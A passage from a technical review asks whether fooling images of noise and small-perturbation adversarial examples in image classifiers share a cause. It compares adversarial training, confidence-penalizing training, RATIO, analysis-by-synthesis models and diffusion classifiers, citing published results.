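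Such a threshold does little against noise, since about 70% of the values in uniform noise are above 0.3 and pass through. The section on data manifolds described an invented pair of ReLU units that ignores small changes and responds to large ones, and Mądry's MNIST network appears to have learned something similar. In this way, training can remove small-perturbation errors but leave the response that makes fooling images possible.

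Galloway and colleagues also made whole images brighter or darker by a constant amount, sometimes by more than the training budget. They report that this lowered accuracy more for adversarially trained networks than for undefended ones, although people can still read a digit on a grey background. Thresholds would explain this on MNIST, because a large enough offset lifts every background pixel above the cutoff.

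### Confident labels for noise

To test networks on inputs far from the data, Schott and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until the probability of a chosen digit reached at least 0.9. They call the results *distal adversarials*. Both the ordinary network and Mądry's classified unrecognizable images as digits with this level of confidence. The published examples are all classified as "1", and the paper gives no success rate, so they show that such images exist but not how common they are.

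Galloway and colleagues started from weak Gaussian noise and took 100 gradient steps towards each of the ten labels, on two adversarially trained MNIST networks and two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry's group. All four networks assigned the target label with 100% confidence every time. Most of the images were unrecognizable, but a 3, a 4 and a 7 were almost legible for one of the MNIST networks, and the "ship" images had more blue near their corners for both CIFAR-10 networks. The test used a fixed random seed, so it covers few starting points, but it shows that high confidence on unrecognizable images wasn't limited to the digit 1 or to MNIST.

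These searches had no set limit on how much they could change an image, whereas robust accuracy is measured under small changes only. That difference alone might explain the contrast between the two failures. A fairer comparison allows changes of the same maximum size to photographs and to noise.

### The same budget from photographs and from noise

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) ran this comparison in *Better the Devil you Know*. They used PGD to push different kinds of starting image towards a target class, with the same budget for every kind. The target was either a random class other than the network's current answer or the class it gave the lowest probability. The table gives the success rates against networks trained with Mądry's method. VOC12 is another collection of photographs.

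| Starting images | CIFAR-10 network, random target | CIFAR-10 network, least likely target | MNIST network, random target | MNIST network, least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 5.1% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 22.9% | 5.1% | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 44.9% | 4.9% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| VOC12 photographs | 54.9% | 11.3% | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 7.1% | 100% | 100% |

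Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the attack with random targets succeeded almost every time, starting from both familiar and unfamiliar images. Adversarial training cut the success rate to 22.9% for CIFAR-10 photographs but only to 87.9% for noise. Most of its protection against small perturbations therefore did not extend to noise, even with the same budget of 8/255.

But when the target was the least likely class, noise succeeded in only 7.1% of attempts, and the network then gave the target an average confidence of 39%. If the random targets were spread evenly over the nine available classes, the success rate for the other eight must have been about 98%. So the network seems to have one class that noise rarely reaches, while noise almost always reaches the other eight. Testing only the least likely class would have suggested that adversarial training protects noise nearly as well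 as photographs.

An attack counts as successful here if the model ranks the target class first, but a fooling image also needs high confidence. On CIFAR-10, the successful noise images with random targets averaged 86% confidence, up from 52% before the attack, so many of them fall short of 99%. On MNIST, the average was 100%, but unaltered noise already received 92%.

The MNIST budget of 0.3 is large enough to draw a visible digit in noise by darkening the background and brightening the strokes. A successful attack on MNIST therefore doesn't necessarily produce a fooling image, although the pictures from Schott and from Galloway suggest that most would be unrecognizable. The CIFAR-10 comparison avoids this problem because a change of 8/255 is far too faint to draw anything over strong noise.

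The table also shows that distance from the training data can't be the only factor. Handwritten digits resemble nothing in CIFAR-10, yet the CIFAR-10 network was harder to fool with perturbed digits than with perturbed photographs from its own test set. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the digits' specific structure explains this. The MNIST network, by contrast, could be fooled with perturbed versions of every kind of unfamiliar image they tried.

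They found the reverse on ImageNet. They tested a network trained with *adversarial logit pairing*, a variant of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between the logits of clean and perturbed images. Starting from photographs, the attack with random targets succeeded 99.4% of the time at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Starting from noise, the same attack succeeded 48.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 45%. So noise isn't always the easier starting point, perhaps because ImageNet has many more classes to reach.

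A proof of robustness, like the training objective, covers only inputs near the real data. Sehwag and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained with a method that gives a provable upper limit on errors near real digits. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, attacks towards random target classes succeeded for 0.6% of attempts starting from digits and 79.0% of those starting from noise images, with 99% average confidence on the noise. When the target was the least likely class, attacks starting from noise never succeeded.

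On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the same provable method had rates of 15.1% from photographs and 29.1% from noise, but its average confidence on the successful noise images was only 32%, too low for them to count as fooling images. It isn't clear that this low confidence is an improvement, because the network classified just 66.2% of clean test images correctly, and its confidence on those was only 57%.

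### Plain noise gets worse and optimized noise gets better

A network's confidence on noise is separate from how quickly that confidence rises when someone alters the noise. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) measured both on four datasets in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*. Their score is the probability that a random real test image gets higher confidence than a random noise image, so 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a constant has little effect on this score because it compares ranks.

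The optimized version searched around each image of uniform noise for the change that raised confidence most. The L2 limit on that change was 1.0 for small images and 7.0 for Restricted ImageNet, which has larger images and nine broad classes. The adversarially trained networks in the table were trained with half those limits, 0.5 and 3.5.

| Data | Plain noise, ordinary network | Plain noise, adversarially trained | Optimized noise, ordinary network | Optimized noise, adversarially trained |
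|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 83.2% | 9.4% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.2% | 58.5% | 2.5% | 27.9% |
| SVHN | 99.9% | 97.2% | 51.1% | 73.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 98.7% | 88.2% | 0.0% | 43.3% |

On all four datasets, adversarial training made plain noise harder to tell from real images by confidence, but it made optimized noise much easier to tell from them. The networks had never trained on noise, so the improvement on optimized noise carried over from training on photographs.

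A flatter response around noise would explain the improvement. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is less confident on noise than on most photographs, but a tiny aligned change to the noise makes it more confident than on most photographs. In the adversarially trained network, a change of the same size has less effect, around noise as around photographs. But the training objective doesn't determine how confident the network is on noise before any change, and that confidence rose relative to its confidence on real images.

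The benefit is also incomplete. The 62.0% result on CIFAR-10 means that optimized noise still gets higher confidence than a real photograph in more than a third of comparisons. The search that produced this noise was limited to moving it a distance of only 1.0, whereas an unrestricted search for fooling images has no limit on distance.

Training details that hardly affect small-perturbation robustness can have a large effect on how a network responds to noise. Augustin and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 network with one from Mądry's group, trained with the same L2 budget. The robust accuracies at that budget were nearly equal, at 70.4% and 69.3%, but the scores on plain uniform noise were 83.2% and 46.1%. The second network was therefore slightly more confident, on average, about noise than about photographs. On optimized uniform noise, the scores fell to 62.0% and 20.7%.

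Augustin and colleagues attribute the difference to the more aggressive image alterations they used during training, such as cutting patches out of pictures, though other training settings may also have contributed. Either way, the large gap between these two networks is hard to explain by a single shared cause, because networks with equal resistance to small changes should then be about equally hard to fool.

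The results also depend on the kind of noise. On smoothed noise, the two networks scored similarly, with 94.9% and 93.7% before optimization and 67.9% and 62.9% after it. The ordinary network fell from 94.3% to 0.0%. If only smoothed noise had been tested, adversarial training would have appeared to improve resistance to optimized noise without any drawback.

Training with a larger perturbation budget didn't consistently improve results either. Halving the L2 budget from 0.5 to 0.25 lowered robust accuracy at 0.5 from 70.4% to 65.0%. It raised the score for plain uniform noise from 83.2% to 94.6% and for optimized uniform noise from 62.0% to 67.8%, but lowered the score for optimized smoothed noise from 67.9% to 38.8%. A single score for noise resistance would hide these opposite changes.

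### Gradients that draw recognizable objects

The strongest reason to think that adversarial training affects more than the images very close to each photograph is visual. *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos, 2021) shows a photograph of a bird changed step by step towards "ship" on two ResNet-18 networks. The picture becomes a noisy bird with the ordinary network, while a ship gradually appears with the adversarially trained one.

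They credit the observation to Tsipras and colleagues and describe several uses of it. Santurkar and colleagues used the gradients of a robust classifier to fill in missing parts of pictures and sharpen low-resolution ones, tasks that usually require a model trained to generate images. Other researchers approximately recovered training images from a robust network's internal features. Large changes made to an image using a robust model can produce a recognizable picture even when the starting image is noise.

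Helland and VanHoudnos explain the effect by *smoothness*, meaning that the output changes slowly as the input changes. For a small L-infinity budget, the loss is nearly linear over the allowed changes, and the inner maximum in Mądry's objective becomes

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_1,$$

where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The ordinary loss puts the boundary between the classes. The added term penalizes a steep response at the training images.

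The two-coordinate Gaussian example from the discussion of non-robust features shows why adversarial training could make gradients meaningful. The most accurate linear classifier in that example relied mostly on the faint coordinate rather than the strong one, so a gradient step mostly changed the faint one.

Now suppose an attacker can shift each coordinate by 0.15. The strong coordinate's mean falls from 1 to 0.85 at worst, but the faint one's falls from 0.1 to −0.05. Any weight on the faint coordinate now hurts more than it helps, so the best robust linear classifier ignores it. Its gradient points entirely along the strong coordinate, where the classes differ by a large amount. In a photograph, such large differences are more likely to be shapes and colours that people notice.

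In this linear example, the faint coordinate stops mattering at every distance, so a search from a meaningless starting point can't exploit it either. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network, because the approximation above describes the gradient close to training images, and a search from noise begins far from them. The flatter response that Augustin and colleagues measured around noise suggests that some of the smoothness does extend that far.

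Helland and VanHoudnos support their explanation with pictures, but they don't count how often people recognize them. They found that smoothing methods that gave less adversarial robustness also gave less recognizable perturbations. They also cite earlier work in which the effect appeared without adversarial training. One method limits how fast a network's output can change. Another, *randomized smoothing*, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Different smoothing methods all lead to recognizable changes, so smoothness is a more plausible cause than a peculiarity of PGD.

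### Confidence that arrives before the object

Augustin and colleagues provide the evidence that best reconciles a network's recognizable gradients with its confidence in nonsense images. They ran a 500-step search that raised a network's confidence in a chosen class while staying within a fixed L2 distance of the starting picture. Starting from test photographs, the search on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network added pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. Class features began to appear at a distance of 1.0. An ordinary network became very confident almost at once, but the search added only fine-grained noise.

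The search was repeated from images outside the ten classes, taken from a large collection of small pictures. With the adversarially trained network, it again produced features of the target class, but the network was overconfident before any strong features were visible.

A search may produce a fooling image when the network first becomes confident, and then a recognizable object, such as a cat, if it continues to a large distance. Schott's search aimed only for 90% confidence, while many demonstrations of recognizable gradients use large changes and show the end of the search, so both results can be correct for the same network.

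The stopping point can't explain everything, because Galloway's images reached 100% confidence and most were still unrecognizable. Those networks' overall robustness probably matters too. Among the 18 networks compared earlier, the one that still produced noise for every class was about as robust as Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, while more robust ones produced some recognizable animals. This fits a gradual effect in which weakly robust networks still produce mostly fooling images and more robust ones begin to produce pictures of the class.

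That trend can fail across datasets. Mądry's MNIST network has 88% robust accuracy in Schott's tests at the L-infinity budget it was trained for, far above any of the CIFAR-10 figures, yet it still accepts unrecognizable images as digits. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so a network can resist changes of 0.3 by thresholding pixels, without learning what a digit looks like. Pixel values in photographs are spread over the whole range, so no single threshold separates the object from the background. A network for photographs has to resist attacks some other way, which may rely more on visible shapes.

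The starting image also matters. A photograph already has edges, smooth areas and a background, and a search can turn a bird's wing into part of a ship by changing some of them. A search that starts from uniform noise has to create all of this structure. An altered photograph can therefore look convincing after a change that would leave noise looking like noise. Tests that start from photographs provide little evidence about how a network labels noise.

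### Lower confidence and fixed thresholds

Low confidence, which complicated the measurements of class regions, is common among robust networks. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, collected 71 robust networks from RobustBench and trained an ordinary counterpart for each architecture. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ordinary networks were highly confident in both correct and incorrect answers. The robust ones were less confident in both, especially in their mistakes, even on clean images.

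A fixed confidence threshold can therefore mislead in either direction. Suppose a robust network gives typical photographs 65% confidence and noise 60%. No noise image passes a 90% threshold, so the network seems to have no fooling images, yet its confidence barely separates noise from photographs. If another network gives photographs 99% and noise 91%, every noise image passes the threshold, even though the gap between the two figures is larger.

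Augustin and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each network's logits by a constant, chosen to match its confidence on real images to its accuracy as closely as possible. They then averaged each network's confidence over six kinds of unfamiliar image, four of them photographs and two of them noise. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network averaged 62.0%, compared with 55.8% for their adversarially trained network and 62.7% for the one from Mądry's group. After the adjustment, adversarial training had reduced confidence on unfamiliar images only slightly in their network and not at all in the one from Mądry's group.

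Grabinski and colleagues didn't test noise images, but one of their results also suggests that lower confidence on familiar errors doesn't guarantee lower confidence on unfamiliar ones. A robust network's confidence helped identify its errors on clean images and under PGD, the kind of attack that adversarial training prepares for. Under Square Attack, which makes random changes within the perturbation budget until the label flips, its confidence was about as unhelpful as an ordinary network's.

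Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Some of the robust networks had used extra training data, while none of their ordinary counterparts had. The type of activation function and the way a network shrinks its internal images also strongly affected confidence. Networks with two of the architectures had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training. They were underconfident when right but comparatively confident when wrong.

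Adversarial training therefore gives mixed evidence on whether fooling images and adversarial examples have the same cause. It makes noise harder to manipulate with small perturbations, and some fooling images for the more robust CIFAR-10 networks become recognizable objects. Both effects are consistent with a shared mechanism, such as a steep response to faint patterns. But confidence on plain noise can rise while robust accuracy improves, and an MNIST network can resist small changes to digits in a way that gives almost no protection on static. The training objective doesn't directly reward low confidence on images far from the training data, so fixing that part of the problem requires a method that either models what real images look like or trains for low confidence on other images.

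## Generative models and low-confidence training as tests of a shared cause

Training for low confidence on unfamiliar images and modeling what real images look like are further interventions that can test for a shared cause. But it is easy to lower confidence without improving anything, so the comparison has to rule that out first.

### Lowering every confidence at once

*Temperature scaling* divides all of a network's logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Suppose a three-class network gives a photograph the logits 8, 0 and 0, and a static image the logits 6, 0 and 0. Its confidence is 99.9% for the photograph and 99.5% for the static, so the static counts as a fooling image at a 99% threshold. With $T=4$, the top logits become 2 and 1.5, and the confidences fall to 79% and 69%. Neither image now reaches the threshold, and the two confidences are still close.

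Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive constant. This never changes which logit is largest, so every small-perturbation adversarial example still fools the model. Someone who counted fooling images with confidence above 99% would conclude that temperature scaling fixes fooling images but not adversarial examples, which would look like evidence for separate causes. Comparing the model's confidence on static and on real images at the same temperature avoids this mistake.

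Augustin and colleagues chose $T$ for each network by minimizing the *expected calibration error*, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a network is right on 80% of the images it classifies with about 90% confidence, the gap in that bin is 10 percentage points. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was overconfident and needed $T=1.61$. The networks trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar images needed values between 0.10 and 0.43, because they had become very underconfident on real images too. Half of their training images had no correct label, so training had fitted their confidence to a mix in which half of all images have none. Without the correction, low-confidence training would have looked more successful than it was.

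### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues added noise images $z$ to the training data and penalized confidence on them:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_k\log p_k(z)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled images. The second is smallest when each of the $K$ classes gets probability $1/K$. Hein and colleagues set $\lambda=1$, so half of each training batch was noise, and called the method *confidence enhancing data augmentation* (CEDA).

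The second method, *adversarial confidence enhancing training* (ACET), replaces each noise image with the nearby image that gets the highest confidence. Training searches for that image in 40 gradient steps, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. ACET is therefore adversarial training that starts from noise images, with equal confidence in every class as the target. The test used a longer search of 200 steps.

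Both methods reduced confidence on plain noise to the level of an even split across classes (10% with ten classes, 1% with a hundred) and changed the error on clean test images by less than one percentage point. The table gives mean confidence on optimized noise and on real test images perturbed by up to 0.3 per pixel for MNIST and 0.1 for the other datasets. On optimized noise, ordinary networks reach a mean confidence of 100% on every dataset.

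| Data | Optimized noise, CEDA | Optimized noise, ACET | Perturbed real images, ordinary | Perturbed real images, CEDA | Perturbed real images, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.2% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 85.4% |
| SVHN | 94.6% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 11.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.5% | 1.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 86.3% |

Outside MNIST, CEDA did little to lower confidence on either optimized noise or perturbed photographs, much like the noise-trained maxout network. ACET lowered confidence on both, although its training included no perturbed photographs. Hein and colleagues hadn't fully expected this, because perturbed photographs lie close to real ones and far from noise.

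The result is suggestive, but whether a small perturbation causes an error depends on the label, not on confidence, and the table doesn't show how many labels ACET kept correct.

ACET also didn't produce low confidence on every kind of unfamiliar image. For the CIFAR-10 network, mean confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, but it stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show objects from other classes. Hein and colleagues also repeated their test with scaled-up, clipped noise. Ordinary networks had given nearly all of these images more than 95% confidence. With ACET, the share of images above 95% was 3.4% for CIFAR-10 but 50.2% for SVHN. An SVHN network can therefore have low confidence on worst-case smooth noise and still have high confidence on nearly white images with scattered specks.

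### Training against both failures

Augustin and colleagues measured what ACET does to labels. They replaced the noise with everyday pictures from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, and they limited the search by the L2 norm. They also combined ACET with adversarial training to make *RATIO*, which minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_i}L(y,x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_o}L(\text{even split},z+\delta)\Big].$$

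The first term trains the model to give the correct label throughout a small ball around each real image $x$. The second trains it to assign equal probabilities to all classes throughout a ball around each unfamiliar picture $z$. Removing the second term gives adversarial training. Removing only the search in the first term gives ACET, and removing both searches gives *outlier exposure*, which resembles CEDA but uses pictures instead of noise.

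The table compares these versions on CIFAR-10. The last three columns show the ranking score from the discussion of adversarial training, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The search for the optimized images could move up to an L2 distance of 1.0.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 | Plain uniform noise | Optimized uniform noise | Optimized images, average of six kinds |
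|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 43.1% | 8.7% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 94.6% | 67.8% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 83.2% | 62.0% | 57.4% |
| RATIO, budget 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 84.3% |
| RATIO, budget 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 83.6% |

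RATIO does well on both failures, but it trains against each with a separate term, so we would expect this even if their causes were unrelated. ACET's result is more informative because it reaches 52.3% robust accuracy without being trained to label perturbed photographs correctly. This figure comes from AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't need gradients, so it is unlikely that the network only seems robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker.

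Outlier exposure used the same extra pictures as ACET but had a robust accuracy of 0.0%, so the pictures alone don't protect the labels. The protection comes from keeping the output flat around each picture. Adversarial training showed transfer in the other direction, from photographs to optimized noise. Together, the two results are good evidence that a steep response to faint patterns contributes to both failures. The comparison is imperfect because the ACET network was a ResNet-18 and the others were ResNet-50s, as ACET training kept failing on the larger network. The change of architecture is unlikely to explain a 52-point difference, but it could account for small differences between ACET and RATIO.

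Adding the second term to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 5.5 points at the smaller perturbation limit and 2.9 points at the larger one. Augustin and colleagues explain that both terms reward the model for keeping its output constant within a small ball around each image, so the unfamiliar images serve as extra training data for learning this.

The transfer is much weaker on other datasets. On SVHN, ACET's robust accuracy was 28.8%, against 68.1% for adversarial training, and RATIO scored only 0.3 points higher than adversarial training. Augustin and colleagues suspect that everyday pictures are too easy to tell from house numbers, so a network can treat the two differently. That can't explain the result on Restricted ImageNet, where the unfamiliar pictures were photographs from ImageNet's remaining classes. There, ACET scored 100.0% on uniform noise optimized within an L2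 distance of 7.0, but its robust accuracy at a distance of 3.5 was 6.2%. A network can therefore be almost impossible to fool with images optimized from noise, at least within a distance of 7.0, and still mislabel nearly every photograph after a small change. The search during training took only 10 steps on these larger images, and training with a stronger search might have transferred better.

Adversarially trained networks become overconfident early in searches that start from unfamiliar pictures, and RATIO also corrects this. With RATIO, confidence typically stays low until clear features of the class appear. The two kinds of network behave much alike around real photographs but respond differently to unfamiliar pictures, which adversarial training does not include.

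### Matching images to stored prototypes

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, proposed an architectural change that would help with both failures without extra training images. Their network stores 2,000 learned patterns, or *memories*, each with a weight for every pixel and every class. To classify an image, the network measures how well it matches each memory, raises each positive match to a power $n$, and uses the results as votes on the class.

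The power $n$ controls how many memories affect the classification. If two memories match an image with strengths 1 and 0.8, they contribute 1 and 0.64 at $n=2$. At $n=30$ they contribute 1 and 0.001, so the result depends almost entirely on the best match. Training therefore produces different memories at different powers. At low powers the memories become fragments that several digits share, and the network is equivalent to one with rectified linear units. At high powers most memories become prototypes of a single digit. Test error on MNIST barely changes, at 1.51% for $n=2$ and 1.80% for $n=30$.

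Krotov and Hopfield started from weak Gaussian noise and followed the gradient towards each digit. This produced speckled fooling images at $n=2$ and $n=3$, and recognizable digits at $n=20$ and $n=30$. They then took real digits and moved each one towards the network's second choice of label until it lay on the boundary between the two labels. At low powers the result looked like the original digit with some speckle. At $n=30$ it looked like a blend of two digits, or like the original with a faint second digit on top.

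Both failures therefore seem to shrink as $n$ rises, as we would expect if they shared a cause. But most of this evidence consists of example pictures. Krotov and Hopfield don't give the length of the perturbations or the accuracy at a fixed budget. Their figures measure how well images made to fool the low-power networks transfer to the $n=30$ network, which correctly classified 97% of the perturbed digits and gave the fooling images about 10% confidence. Attacking the $n=30$ network directly is a harder test, and a gradient search that ends at a digit doesn't rule out fooling images that another search would find.

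It is also unclear which change helped, because a high power both makes the network less linear and replaces shared fragments with prototypes. Krotov and Hopfield found that using higher powers in an otherwise ordinary network helped less than their full model did, so nonlinearity is probably only part of the reason.

### Weight decay and low precision

Galloway and colleagues argued that both fooling images and small-perturbation adversarial examples work because networks have too much spare capacity, which lets them respond to inputs that training never covers. They tried to reduce this capacity with much stronger weight decay than usual and with *low precision*, which means storing each weight in a few bits (a one-bit weight has only two possible values).

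In one experiment, small convolutional networks were trained on MNIST, and images were generated by taking 100 gradient steps from noise towards each digit. With strong weight decay, the images looked like plausible digits, and the networks gave them between 35.2% and 52.2% confidence. With one-bit weights, the images also looked like digits, and confidence was between 45.6% and 78.0%. Mądry's adversarially trained networks had given 100% confidence in the same kind of test, mostly to unrecognizable images.

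The low confidences are weak evidence, because weight decay shrinks the logits just as a high softmax temperature does, and Galloway and colleagues don't report confidence on real digits for comparison. The pictures are better evidence, because rescaling the logits can't change them from static to recognizable digits.

The small-perturbation tests used two-class linear models that separate 3s from 7s, attacked with one fast gradient sign step of 0.1. A full-precision model with weight decay kept 81.1% accuracy, and an 8-bit version did slightly better at 84.8%. One-bit versions did worse, ranging from 34.0% to 66.7% depending on how training began and whether some of the weights were removed.

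On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues combined weight decay with adversarial training. Searches for fooling images that started from noise reached confidences of 28.6% to 53.6%. Robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 was about 40%, only 5.6 points below that of Mądry's much larger network, but clean accuracy was 56%. Without a comparison network that used only one of the two methods, we can't tell how much the weight decay contributed.

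On ImageNet, low precision gave almost no protection against small perturbations. Under the fast gradient sign attack with a budget of 2/255, the error was 97.9% for a full-precision ResNet-18 and 96.8% for one with one-bit weights and activations. Low precision also raised the error on clean images from 38.8% to 59.6%.

Weight decay is also hard to increase in large networks. Galloway and colleagues retrained Mądry's CIFAR-10 architecture with 10 or 100 times the usual amount and never got above 30% test accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer of a maxout network stalled training on MNIST, and that smaller coefficients didn't help. Ordinary amounts of weight decay don't prevent fooling. All of Hein's ordinary networks used it, and they still classified optimized noise with 100% confidence. So no large network has clearly reproduced the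 toy model's result, in which weight decay removed both failures.

### Is discriminative training to blame?

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that fooling images arise because discriminative networks don't learn what images of each class look like. A *generative* model learns the joint probability $p(x,y)$ of an image and a label, so it can also estimate $p(x)$, the probability of the image alone. They proposed that such a model could lower its confidence in a label when the image has a very low $p(x)$.

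The discounting is essential. By Bayes' rule, a generative classifier's confidence in a class is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(c)},$$

and the division removes all information about whether any class explains the image well. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a static image has a log-likelihood of −5,000 as a cat and −5,010 as a dog. Both are terrible explanations, but the first is $e^{10}$ times better, so the classifier is 99.995% confident that the static is a cat.

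Lowering a model's confidence on unlikely inputs does not by itself make it resist small perturbations. A slightly altered photograph may be almost as likely as the original, and even if the model does become less confident, it still assigns the wrong label. If a generative classifier resists small perturbations, the resistance must come from how it compares the classes.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether generative training prevents small-perturbation errors, using a *multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine* (MP-DBM), which learns the joint distribution of pixels and labels. They chose this model because it classifies well without a separate discriminative network and because they could compute its gradients. It misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits, but 97.5% after one fast gradient sign step of 0.25, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network. Generative training is therefore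 not enough to prevent these errors. They didn't report how the model responds to noise, so we don't know whether it would have been harder to fool with noise.

JEM-0, a second generative model, uses one network as both a classifier and a model of the image distribution. Its designers had claimed that such models don't confidently classify nonsensical images. Augustin and colleagues retested it for both failures on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 was 40.5%, against 0.0% for an ordinary network. But its ranking score on plain uniform noise was 11.8%, against 95.0% for the ordinary network, so it usually assigned higher confidence to noise than to photographs. Optimizing the noise lowered the score to 2.5%.

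JEM-0 therefore improved greatly on one failure and got worse on the other, which is hard to reconcile with a single cause. The comparison is a fair test of JEM-0's labels but not of Nguyen's idea, because the score uses softmax confidence and leaves out the model's estimate of how likely an image is.

### Analysis by synthesis

Schott and colleagues built a generative classifier that did well on both failures on MNIST. Their *analysis by synthesis* (ABS) model has a separate image generator for each digit, trained only on that digit. Each generator $G_c$ turns a short code $z$ into a picture. To classify an image $x$, the model searches every generator for the code that best reproduces it, first trying 8,000 random codes and then refining the best one over 50 gradient steps. Each class gets the score

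$$\ell_c(x)=\max_z\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2-\text{penalty}(z)\Big]+\text{constant},$$

where the penalty discourages unusual codes and $\sigma$ sets how much a mismatch matters. The class with the highest score wins.

Leaving out the penalty makes it easy to see why small perturbations have little effect. Let $d_c$ be the distance from the image to the nearest picture that generator $c$ can draw. The label is then the class with the smallest distance. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ moves the image by $\varepsilon$, so no distance can change by more than that. If the true class $y$ is closest, no perturbation shorter than

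$$\tfrac12\min_{c\ne y}(d_c-d_y)$$

can change the label. An image at a distance of 4 from the nearest 3 and 6 from the nearest 8 stays a 3 under any change shorter than 1, if other digits are no closer. Many small changes can't add up to a large effect here, as they do in a dot product, because the score depends on distance in pixel space. With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated a guaranteed distance of 0.69 on average, provided that the search over codes finds the best one.

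Distance alone doesn't prevent fooling, since the division in Bayes' rule can still make a poor match look certain. Schott and colleagues therefore added a constant $\eta$ to every class:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\ell_y(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c\big(e^{\alpha\ell_c(x)}+\eta\big)}.$$

With ten classes and $\eta=0.01$, confidence on a real digit is 92% if the true class has an exponential of 1 and the others are close to 0. For static, the largest exponential might be $10^{-6}$ and the others $10^{-10}$. Confidence would then be 99.9% without $\eta$, but adding $\eta$ makes all ten numerators almost exactly 0.01, so confidence falls to 10%.

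Adding the same constant $\eta$ to every class's score never changes the label, so it has no effect on small-perturbation errors. The two repairs in ABS are therefore partly separate, but they share one ingredient. Both use scores that fall as an image moves away from the data, and $\eta$ doesn't work without them. When Schott and colleagues applied the same formula to ordinary convolutional networks, it didn't help with unrecognizable images. Hein's theorem suggests this is because the gap between such a network's leading logit and the others tends to grow far from the data.

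At an L2 budget of 1.5, ABS had a robust accuracy of 80%, against 8% for an ordinary network and 35% for Mądry's. When an attacker could change 12 pixels by any amount, ABS had 78%, the ordinary network 19% and Mądry's 0%. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, ABS had only 8%. A version that first turns every pixel black or white reached 77% there, but only 39% in the L2 norm. The images that fooled ABS with the smallest perturbations often looked like something between the original digit and the one ABS mistook it for.

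In Schott's search for distal adversarials, the other networks assigned high confidence to images far from the data, but ABS did not. The evidence is again only a few example pictures.

The search inside ABS also prevents attackers from computing exact gradients, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may give it an unfair advantage. To compensate, they used estimated gradients, attacks that need only the label, and an attack designed for ABS, but a stronger attack could still lower the measured robustness to the guaranteed level. The method also didn't extend easily to photographs. A preliminary CIFAR-10 version classified 54% of clean test images correctly.

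### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models describe photographs much better than the generators in ABS do. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can take the image's class as an input. To use it as a classifier, one adds noise to an image, runs the model once with each class as the input, and picks the class that gives the smallest error in removing the noise.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) says that diffusion classifiers are robust to adversarial perturbations, citing Chen and colleagues, and that they make mistakes resembling human ones, citing Jaini and colleagues. This suggests that the MP-DBM failed because of something specific to that model, not because it classifies generatively. A diffusion classifier may still be confident about static, though. It too compares the classes with one another, so one class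 will fit the static slightly better than the rest, and converting its denoising errors into probabilities may turn that small advantage into near-certainty. To avoid this, the classifier would need something like Schott's constant, or a separate check on how well the best class fits.

Diffusion classifiers are slow to run, and the paper notes that competitive models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training. The paper therefore uses diffusion models to improve that training rather than as classifiers. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports good robustness from a classifier that takes a diffusion model's internal features as input, without adversarial training during fine-tuning. That classifier is trained discriminatively, so it doesn't test whether discriminative training is at fault.

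### When unfamiliar images look likely

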